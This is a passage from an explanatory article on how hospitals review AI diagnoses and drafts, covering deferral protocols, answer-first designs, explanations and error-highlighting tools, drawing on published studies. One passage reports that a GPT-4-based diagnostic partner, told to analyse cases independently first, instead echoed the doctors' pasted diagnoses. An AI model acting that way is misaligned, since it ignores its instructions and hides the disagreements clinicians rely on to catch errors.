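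The hospital then tests whether at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are correct. The protocol requires the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the true accuracy, to reach 95%, because a small sample can look good by luck. If 59 of 60 accepted diagnoses are correct, the observed accuracy is 98.3% but the bound is only 92.9%, so the diagnoses fail the test. With 150 accepted cases, the same formula allows at most three errors.

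The result determines which of three tiers the hospital uses. If the test succeeds, the AI doctor sees each patient once and the system accepts the cases that score above the threshold. If it fails, the AI doctor runs each consultation five times, and the hospital repeats the test using agreement among the five diagnoses as the score. If the second test also fails, clinicians review every case.

### How well the protocol sorted cases

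The main test used 551 records of patients with seven common acute conditions. The AI doctor's diagnosis was correct for 84.03% of the records and wrong for 88. The half with the highest evidence scores contained only three of these errors, so 98.91% of its diagnoses were correct. The other 85 errors (96.59%) were in the half sent for review.

| Score used to pick the accepted half | Correct among accepted cases | Consultations per case |
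|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | about 84% | 1 |
| Probability of the words in the diagnosis | 89.82% | 1 |
| Evidence score | 98.91% | 1 |
| Agreement between five runs | 98.91% | 5 |

The probability of the words did badly, probably because it measures how natural a phrase is more than whether the diagnosis is right. Qiu and colleagues also asked the model to state a probability between 0 and 1 that the evidence was sufficient. It answered 1.0 or 0.95 for more than 60% of the cases, so accepting half of the cases meant choosing among many with the same score. To keep 98% of accepted diagnoses correct, the hospital could accept anywhere from 40% to 60% of cases, depending on how it broke the ties.

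The researchers measured the computing time added by the evidence score at less than 0.3% of a consultation, but they did not measure how long clinicians would need to review the cases sent to them. If uncertain cases are also the hardest, halving the number of reviews will save less than half of the review time.

Clinicians also have to notice the errors in the cases they review. If they corrected half of the 85 misdiagnoses in the reviewed half, they would miss 42 or 43, about 14 times as many as there are among the auto-accepted cases. Sorting would still help, because a random half would contain only 44 misdiagnoses, and the same clinicians would correct 22 of them. Sorting also raises the error rate in the queue from 16% to 31%, which may help reviewers stay alert. Still, once the risk score is this good, the hospital has more to gain from helping clinicians detect errors than from improving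 the sorting.

### Where the protocol had to fall back on clinicians

In 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, 96.67% of the accepted half were correct. This was so close to the target that most calibration samples failed the test. Qiu and colleagues simulated the protocol on 200 random splits of the cases, and it moved on to five runs in 82.5% of them. With five runs, 99.00% of the accepted half were correct.

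One patient with gallstones shows why repetition helped. The AI doctor diagnosed biliary colic, a passing pain from gallstones, in the first run, but correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, in the other four. The evidence score was high in the first run because the evidence was sufficient, even though the model had misread it. The score doesn't take the diagnosis into account, so it can't detect that kind of mistake.

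Running the AI doctor several times per case did not help with 274 cases from nine specialties. It got only 48% of them right, and only 55.47% in the accepted half. Two larger models raised that figure to 81.02% and 86.13%, but neither met the target even when Qiu and colleagues lowered it to 90%, so clinicians would have had to review everything. In a case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, three of the small model's five runs found a positive tuberculosis test, but each gave a different wrong diagnosis.

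The last group was 181 hospital patients with one of two types of liver cancer. With complete records, the model was correct for 98.90% of the accepted half. The protocol still deferred every case in 72% of the simulations, because the calibration samples contained only 60 accepted cases and a single error failed the test. The high accuracy was also less impressive than it looks. Every accepted patient had the more common cancer, and a simple search for cancer terms in the scan reports did as well as the model over the whole group. Accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.51% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the records, and to 84.62% when they removed the scan reports entirely. After either change, the protocol deferred every case in at least 98.5% of the simulations.

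Running the model five times did not help with the liver cases that had missing information, because it often made the same mistake every time. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they tested seven models in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. Disagreement between repeated answers revealed arbitrary errors but not confident, reproducible ones, which they consider the most worrying clinically. They recommend using disagreement to sort cases, but never treating its absence as proof that an answer is correct.

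The protocol's willingness to defer everything is its best safety feature, but it depends on the hospital having enough past cases with reliable diagnoses, and on new patients resembling them. In the liver data, accuracy among accepted cases fell steadily as the rarer cancer became more common. All of the results come from old records, and a version of the same small model played the patient and judged most of the diagnoses. (A larger model agreed with its judgement in over 99% of the 551 acute cases.)

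### Sending the case to whoever is more likely to be right

A reviewer helps only by doing better than the AI, so deciding who should take a case requires estimating the clinician's accuracy as well as the AI's risk of error. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right about one scan and the clinician has a 65% chance, while for a second scan the AI's chance is 85% and the clinician's is 97%. The clinician should read the second scan, even though the AI is more likely to be wrong about the first.

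In machine learning, *learning to defer* means training a system to decide, case by case, whether to use the AI's answer or hand the decision to a person. If the system considers each case separately, it may hand over 300 cases to a clinician who has time for 100. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by dividing a group of cases among the AI and several experts, limiting each expert's workload and weighting some errors as more serious than others. To do the same, a hospital would need data on how well each of its clinicians performs on each kind of case, which few hospitals have.

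*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports data of this kind from 180 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

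The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.3 in the best-fitting model, where 1 would be full weight. They also treated this evidence as independent of their own reading, even though the AI and the radiologist look at the same image and an ambiguous shadow can mislead both. If both find the shadow suspicious, that is weaker evidence than two separate tests, and a radiologist who counts the AI as a second test becomes overconfident.

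This is consistent with the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong suggestions. A radiologist can give too little weight to a correct, high-confidence suggestion and still let a low-confidence one worsen a good initial assessment.

### The human or the AI, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to work out who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They weighed the cost of mistakes against the cost of the radiologist's time, at $4 a minute. An unaided reading took 2.7 minutes and so cost about $11. Readings with AI took longer.

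When a missed finding cost less than about $100, the best policy assigned almost every case to the AI. At higher costs, radiologists took over some cases. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, their share rose to about half. For abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest, their share reached only 10%, even when a missed finding was very costly. The best policy withheld the AI's prediction in most of the cases that went to a radiologist. Dividing cases this way could reduce both mistakes and reading time compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

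Time is therefore part of the case against showing radiologists the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident, it tends to do better alone than a radiologist who can overrule it, and it takes none of the radiologist's time. When it is uncertain, its prediction takes time to consider and makes the radiologist's answer worse. In their 2025 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues still concluded that radiologists should not be shown the prediction unless they can learn to combine it correctly with their own reading. If they combined the two perfectly, the best policy would be to show them the prediction in nearly every case they read. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists.

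This result calls for caution because the policy treats each finding separately, but a radiologist reports on the whole X-ray. If the AI has high confidence that there is no opacity but low confidence about the heart, a radiologist still has to read the X-ray. Radiologists who received only the difficult cases might also work differently from those in the experiment, who saw a mixture. The AI dates from 2019, so the shares would probably differ for a current system.

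*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) later tested such a policy in an experiment instead of only calculating its results. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers used a first round of answers to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results in a second round. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those statements made almost no difference.

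In the fact-checking data, participants gave too little weight to the AI because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of clinicians, telling them how accurate the AI is may help less than showing them how often they themselves are wrong.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy gave people a much smaller share of the statements than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial one, and was hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Better AI could reduce the value of review in hospitals too, but a clinician can examine the patient and ask questions, while a fact-checker may know nothing that the AI doesn't. The clinical history made a difference in the radiology experiment for the same reason. A hospital should therefore reserve its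 reviewers for cases where they know something the AI was never given and cases where the AI is unsure.

Dividing the cases is also harder when the AI writes text. A radiologist can read an X-ray without seeing the AI's opinion and lose nothing, but a doctor who answers a patient without the AI's draft has to write the whole reply. Going by the timings from Groningen and Kyoto, working without a draft would add little time for replies but about a minute for each discharge summary.

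Many hospitals require a clinician to sign everything, so they cannot leave any decision to the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to judge every statement did significantly better when they could see the AI's assessment. The advice to keep human and AI judgments separate therefore applies only where the AI is allowed to decide alone the cases it is confident about.

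## Does it matter when and how the AI's suggestion is shown?

Even if a clinician has to sign every case, a hospital can choose when the AI's suggestion appears and what appears with it. The best-known proposal is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. In several experiments this made people follow the AI less often, but they rejected good advice as well as bad. Time per case increased by about a third at most, and sometimes not measurably. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have done little to help clinicians catch its errors.

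### The case for answering first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, look mainly for evidence that supports it, and stop looking early. Answering first makes the clinician examine the case before treating the AI's answer as a second opinion. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine, recommends that clinicians answer first and asks developers to build this order into their software.

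Reviewers can also use disagreements with the AI to decide which cases to recheck. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in ten cases out of 100, a clinician working alone is wrong in 20, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two would then disagree in 26 cases, including eight of the AI's ten errors. A clinician with little time could recheck only those 26.

The clinician still has to work out who is right, and in 18 of the 26 disagreements it is the AI. A clinician who always keeps the first answer makes 20 errors, while one who always switches to the AI's answer makes ten, the same as the AI alone. In the second case, answering first wasted time. Disagreement is also a weaker signal if the AI and the clinician find the same cases difficult, because they then make more of the same mistakes.

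Showing the AI's suggestion only after the clinician has answered adds work, because the clinician has to reach and record a full answer in every case, including the many where the AI is right, and then reconsider a case that already felt finished. Clinicians can also anchor on their own answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made the idea popular in 2021 with *To Trust or to Think*. They tested several forms of cognitive forcing on members of the public, including showing advice only on request or only after the person had answered. People followed wrong advice less often, but they trusted these designs less and were less willing to use them. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Later tests had mixed results. In another 2021 experiment with lay people, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no difference between showing the advice before and after people gave their own answer.

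### Specialists reading X-rays

Clinicians may behave differently on a task they do every day. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image. For each X-ray, the other eight made all 33 decisions before seeing the predictions, and could then change their answers.

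Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even where they disagreed with the AI, they changed about one answer in 20. They would have done better to switch to the AI's answer more often, since the AI alone was right on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for them.

The radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start followed them more often than those who gave their own answers first. They marked 71% of the AI-flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the other group. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap was only two percentage points, so the anchoring mostly affected minor findings.

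Fogliato and colleagues also separately analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was right on these findings, accuracy was 96% for radiologists who saw its prediction at once and 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62% and 66%, respectively. At those rates, answering first produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of the findings. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how a design that catches more of the AI's errors can still lower overall accuracy.

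Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which surprised the researchers. However, the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest over six, so by a rough calculation, answering before seeing the AI's predictions could really have added or saved as much as a minute per image. Answering first may also have added little time because those radiologists often spent very little time on the predictions afterwards.

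When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases if they had seen the AI's predictions from the start, compared with 9% if they had answered first. These rates varied a lot between individuals, but they suggest that people who have already committed to an answer may be less troubled by a conflicting one. This runs against the idea that answering first makes a disagreement more noticeable.

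### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion ought to help most when the AI starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this on 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students in Germany (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

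Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then listen again and change their answers.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants avoided 58% of its errors. Those who saw the AI's answer first avoided 65%, compared with 52% for those who answered first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in a single block could be chance, but the experiment showed no sign that answering first helped.

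The participants who answered first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so in the last block they were giving up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, but 18 said the system had changed when the researchers asked them directly.

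The veterinary radiologists hardly ever changed their answers, while the heart-sound participants changed theirs too readily. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual work. Almost half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience, and few had used digital recordings before. The radiologists may have kept their answers more often because they were surer of their judgement. This is a guess, and experience made no measurable difference within the heart-sound experiment.

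In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, however, doctors rarely replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. They lost more accuracy by ignoring the AI's good advice. Doctors with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

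### Who should name the diagnosis first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the AI's analysis first. Doctors in the other group wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, pasted them into the system with the case, and then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own.

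The doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they assessed the case first, a difference that could be due to chance. Their scores before seeing any AI output averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so the trial mostly shows how well doctors use good advice and provides little evidence of how many errors they would catch.

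Answering first added 57 seconds to the 631 seconds doctors otherwise took. This difference could also be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

The AI also tended to echo the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if the doctor had already pasted them in. The figure was only 3% when the AI had worked from the case alone and its list was compared with the diagnoses of a doctor who had seen the same case. The instructions had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it evidently did not.

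If the AI echoes the doctor's answer, the doctor loses the disagreement that was supposed to show where to look. Software can prevent this by running the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answer. Bihorac advises hospitals to ask vendors for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an impression before receiving the other's.

### Answering first under a deadline

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which members of the public solved logic puzzles, using a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a clock that allowed about a minute per puzzle.

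Without time pressure, it made little difference whether people saw the AI's recommendation before or after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 seconds for those who answered first. Those who saw it first also adopted more of the wrong or second-best recommendations (59% versus 44%).

| Task | Time, AI first | Time, own answer first | Score, AI first | Score, own answer first | Source |
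|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of dogs | about 190 s | about 190 s | 91% | 90% | Fogliato and colleagues |
| Written diagnostic cases | 631 s | 688 s | 85% | 82% | Everett and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles, no clock | 76 s | 79 s | 77% | 79% | Swaroop and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles with a clock | 41 s | 55 s | 74% | 76% | Swaroop and colleagues |

Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation raised the share of faulty recommendations that people rejected by about a third, but it also took about a third longer per puzzle. People would therefore reject about the same number of faulty recommendations per hour either way. At 55 seconds per puzzle, a person who answers first gets through 65 puzzles in an hour, meets 26 faulty recommendations and rejects 15. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person who doesn't answer first gets through about 88 puzzles, meets 35 faulty recommendations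 and rejects 14.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation helped some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into over-reliers, who adopted more faulty recommendations, and those who adopted fewer. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first slowed them down without making them more accurate. The other participants were usually slower when they answered first, and their accuracy was similar.

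This suggests asking reviewers for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion only if they rely on the AI too much, and only on hard cases. The tendency to over-rely was fairly stable, since behaviour in the first half of the session predicted behaviour in the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify over-reliers, so a hospital would have to watch how each reviewer responds to known errors. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of one game-like task, and the researchers did not test a system that adapts in this way.

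When time is short, people may be more likely to stick with whichever answer comes first, whether it is their own or the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments consistent with this. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people who saw an AI prediction at the start moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and accepted more of its recommendations when they had more time to reconsider. A hurried reviewer who answers first may therefore avoid the AI's errors but also miss its corrections.

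### Do explanations help?

Many imaging systems also show which part of a scan influenced their answer, usually as a coloured overlay. This is meant to help clinicians notice when the AI has relied on something irrelevant and reject its answer.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine cases of sudden breathing failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). They had no AI for two cases, predictions from an ordinary model for three and from a systematically biased model for three. Some also saw the image regions each prediction relied on.

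With the ordinary model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With the biased model it was 11.3 points lower, and seeing the highlighted image regions recovered little of the loss. These overlays often showed signs of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some highlighted signs of low bone density in patients over 80, which had no bearing on the diagnosis.

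Overlays do not seem to add much to good predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an overlay. The gain from adding the overlay was not statistically significant.

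For written explanations, the format affects speed and trust more than accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases with an AI that explained itself in a table, a flowchart, a decision tree or highlighted text. Average times ranged from 88 seconds with the table to 106 with the flowchart. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most, but were about equally accurate with all four formats. They were right more than 95% of the time, so the test was too easy to rule out a difference on harder cases. Even so, doctors' trust in a format is not a reason for a hospital to choose it, since the aim of review is for doctors to distrust the AI when it is wrong.

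An explanation may help more if the reviewer can check it quickly. In the alien puzzles, the explanation named an intermediate symptom that the participant could look up in the rules. An overlay on an X-ray shows where the AI found its evidence, but the radiologist still has to interpret that area.

An AI can also ask questions instead of giving an answer. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues on fourth-year medical students in China. A week after the students lost access to their AI tools, 24.6% of those whose AI had only prompted them to explain their reasoning solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who had been able to ask their AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The study tested learning with a single case and did not test whether students caught AI errors. Still, it weakens one argument for having clinicians answer before they see the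 AI's suggestion, which is that working alone is enough to keep their skills sharp.

### Recommendation or information in an emergency

In a trauma room, the team decides as information comes in, so they may not have time to reach their own answer before consulting the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues tested two displays to help with such decisions. One collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings and marked abnormal ones. The other did the same and added a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end.

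Thirty-five clinicians watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds left to answer. A quarter of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 of the clinicians.

Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when the AI gave information and a recommendation as when they had no AI. The odds were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but neither that increase nor the difference between the two displays was statistically significant. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

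The recommendations probably did not cause the whole improvement, because many came too late. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation. Answers that clinicians settled on while the voice was still speaking, before any recommendation, were right 64% of the time in these cases, compared with 55% in the cases with information alone. The two displays worked the same way up to that point, so some of the difference was probably chance.

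Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but the AI would then have less information and make more mistakes. The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted a recommendation at all. Eighteen said they had taken the recommendations into account, and some of them found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed with them. Twelve ignored the recommendations. Some participants worried about legal trouble if they overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong.

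### Which designs are worth their seconds?

When review time is fixed, a design that makes each review a quarter longer catches more errors only if it raises the detection rate by more than a quarter. Having radiologists answer before they see the AI's finding may achieve this. They have to look at the image anyway, and recording an answer to a single question, such as whether a feeding tube is in the right place, adds only a few seconds. Answering first makes most sense when the AI is new and its error rate is unknown, or when readers tend to follow it too easily. When the AI is known to be more accurate than the reader, it is better to show its finding at once.

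The best time to show the AI's suggestion is harder to choose for diagnosis. Everett's trial supports showing a good model's analysis first, but the trained doctors in Pakistan did much worse when their AI's advice was faulty. In a difficult case, it seems reasonable to give doctors an extra minute or so to reach their own answer first, particularly if the AI is also uncertain. Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed showing AI help only when the clinician is unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. This would save time on clear cases, but it depends on clinicians knowing when they need help. In the heart-sound experiment, participants became less confident but no less accurate, so under this rule they would have consulted the AI more often just as it was failing.

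Writing a full answer before reading a draft reply would defeat the purpose of the draft. A doctor could instead read the patient's message and note the main concern before opening the draft. If that added ten seconds to the usual 36 per message, the doctor would have to catch more than 42% of errors, up from a third in the experiment on draft replies, to catch as many per minute. Noting the concern first might help with omissions like the missed ketoacidosis, but it is less likely to help with a mistyped drug name. None of these experiments tested the idea on drafts.

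Having clinicians give their own answer before they see the AI's makes no sense for an alert, because an alert is meant to raise a problem they may not have considered. Showing what triggered the alert is a better use of the clinician's time, because they can then check it without searching the chart.

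## Can tools make checking and correcting faster?

Tools can help reviewers find the evidence behind a statement, or the statement most likely to be wrong, more quickly. But few researchers have timed clinicians using them, and those who did found that they saved little or no time. The best-documented tool showed reviewers many more omissions than they found themselves. The evidence on correction is a little clearer. Telling an AI system what is wrong works far better than just rejecting its answer, and shorter drafts would probably need less editing.

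### Links from a statement to its source

A reviewer who doubts a sentence in an AI summary has to open the chart, find the right note and search it for the relevant line. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe software that finds the line in one click. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the original note. When the clinician clicks a summary sentence, the note opens beside the summary with the matching line highlighted. In the earlier example of a discharge summary with 40 claims, saving ten seconds of searching per claim would raise the number of errors found in ten minutes from about 0.3 to 0.44.

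Forty-six clinicians tried the software on invented charts and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. Some said it saved them a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure review times or test whether any of them caught more errors. Two of the three researchers work for the vendor.

A similar sentence may not support the claim, either. "Takes 5 mg daily" and "takes 50 mg daily" are almost the same, so the software could match them and mark the wrong dose as verified. A clinician who clicks the link and reads both lines can see the difference. Links don't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to click on.

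In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) timed eight physicians as they answered 19 questions about each of several patients with heart failure, using either the chart alone or the chart and an AI summary with references to the source notes. The physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was 87% with the summary and 88% without it. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The references were at the bottom, and one suggestion was to show each source when the reader hovered over the text, to avoid scrolling.

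This experiment can't isolate the effect of the references, because the physicians without them had no summary either. A better test would give two groups the same faulty summary, with links for only one group, and count the errors each group caught per minute.

Even a good draft may take a long time to review if the clinician feels obliged to check all of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 cases with AI drafts. They changed only 8.3% of the content on average, but took about as long as they would have working by hand. The paper therefore argues for tools that let clinicians check selectively.

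### Marking what is doubtful or missing

Highlighting software tries to show the reviewer which sentences to check, and there may be very few of them. In *Reverse Probing* (2026), experts annotated 100 AI-written discharge summaries and found that about 2% of the text, or roughly one passage per summary, had no support in the source. The share was 7% in 100 summaries written by doctors.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that marks both unsupported and missing content in another model's summary. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rates each summary sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the source. It also rates how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. The model gives every rating five times, and CARE averages them into a score between 0 and 1. CARE then marks summary sentences with low support in red, and source sentences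 that seem important and missing from the summary in blue.

In one example, a doctor told a 58-year-old man with heart failure that he had no vision problems after a cataract operation, and the summary left this out. The remark scored 0.5 for importance and 1.0 for being missing, above the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.05, so CARE marked it. CARE marked 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation, including both omissions, and 6 of the 33 summary sentences, including both unsupported ones. The other eight marks were false alarms.

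### How CARE limits missed errors

If the thresholds for missing content are too low, CARE marks almost everything, and if they are too high, it misses omissions. Bedi and colleagues set them with *conformal* methods, which use past documents with known errors to limit the error rate on new documents of the same kind. The limit holds even if the model's scores are poor, although CARE must then mark more sentences. A stronger model, GPT-5, labelled the errors in the past documents.

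For unsupported content, the aim was that no more than 15% of documents should contain an unsupported sentence without a mark. CARE uses the threshold that marks the fewest sentences while satisfying

**(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 15%**

where n is the number of past documents and k is the number of those with at least one unsupported sentence left unmarked. With 350 past documents, k can be at most 51. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next document is a failure too.

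Omissions require two thresholds, one for importance and one for being missing. Here the aim was to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unmarked, on average. Bedi and colleagues considered 441 pairs of thresholds. With so many, an unsafe pair could easily look safe by luck, so they fixed the order of testing in advance:

1. Start with the pair that marks every source sentence and therefore misses nothing.
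2. Test whether the results on past documents would be very unlikely (5% or less) if the pair really missed more than 15% of omissions.
3. If the pair passes, go on to the next one in the order, towards stricter thresholds. At the first failure, stop.
4. Of the pairs that passed, use the one that marks the fewest sentences.

The procedure can approve an unsafe pair only if it passes the first unsafe one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that CARE misses no more than 15% of omissions on average. It needs at least 19 past documents, because with 18, a pair that misses 15% of omissions on average could still have a 5.4% chance of a perfect result (0.85 to the power of 18), which is above the 5% limit.

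The two thresholds have to be tested together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added the other without testing the combination, CARE missed 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the document type.

| Source document | Sentences in the source | Share marked as possible omissions | Share of omissions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26% | 90% |
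| Conversation during a visit | 52 | 29% | 89% |
| Record of a hospital stay | 115 | 62% | 90% |
| Several notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 66% | 91% |

CARE meets its target on long records only by marking most of the text. For a discharge summary, the clinician would have to look at about 236 sentences, which is less than the whole record but still too many for a quick check.

The 15% limit is also an average, so it does not guarantee that any particular summary is complete. On long documents, CARE left at least one omission unmarked in 56% to 94% of cases. CARE also depends on what GPT-5 classifies as an omission. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of visit conversations, CARE missed 7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's.

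### What reviewers did with the marks

Three clinicians then reviewed 25 documents each, about half of them with CARE's marks. They highlighted important source content missing from each summary and edited the summary.

| Result | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or marked by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
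| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result, an increase from 50.4% to 79.0%, counts every omission that CARE marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The clinicians' own detection rose by only ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). All three clinicians also co-authored the paper. Much of the main result comes from the clinician who found the fewest omissions unaided, whose figure rose from 20% to 68% once CARE's marks were counted.

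The edited summaries don't show a benefit from CARE either. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, and by its labels editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences with CARE and 47% without it, but were no more likely to change the marked ones than the unmarked ones.

One reason may be the number of false alarms. CARE showed about 25 possible omissions per review, and by GPT-5's labels only 17.7% were real. Spending 30 seconds on each would have taken longer than the whole review. The clinicians' own highlights matched GPT-5's labels even less often, at 15.2%, so some of these false alarms may be disagreements about what belongs in a summary.

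### Do reviewers stop looking where nothing is marked?

The main objection to highlighting is that reviewers may stop checking unmarked sentences because they look safe. This is a reasonable concern, because in earlier experiments the prescribing students and the breast-screening readers both missed more of what the software failed to flag than they did when working without it.

CARE's reader study shows no such effect. CARE marked 56.7% of the omissions. Clinicians found about half of the unmarked ones (22.3% of all omissions), much the same share as they found without CARE. They highlighted about two thirds of the marked omissions, so if they had looked only at the marks, they would have found 38% of all omissions, fewer than with no tool.

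This is only weak reassurance, because the three clinicians helped with the research, knew they were looking for omissions and took over 11 minutes per document. A doctor with 36 seconds for a message might look only at the marks. A hospital could test this by removing the marks from some known errors and checking whether reviewers still catch them.

### A second model that lists possible errors

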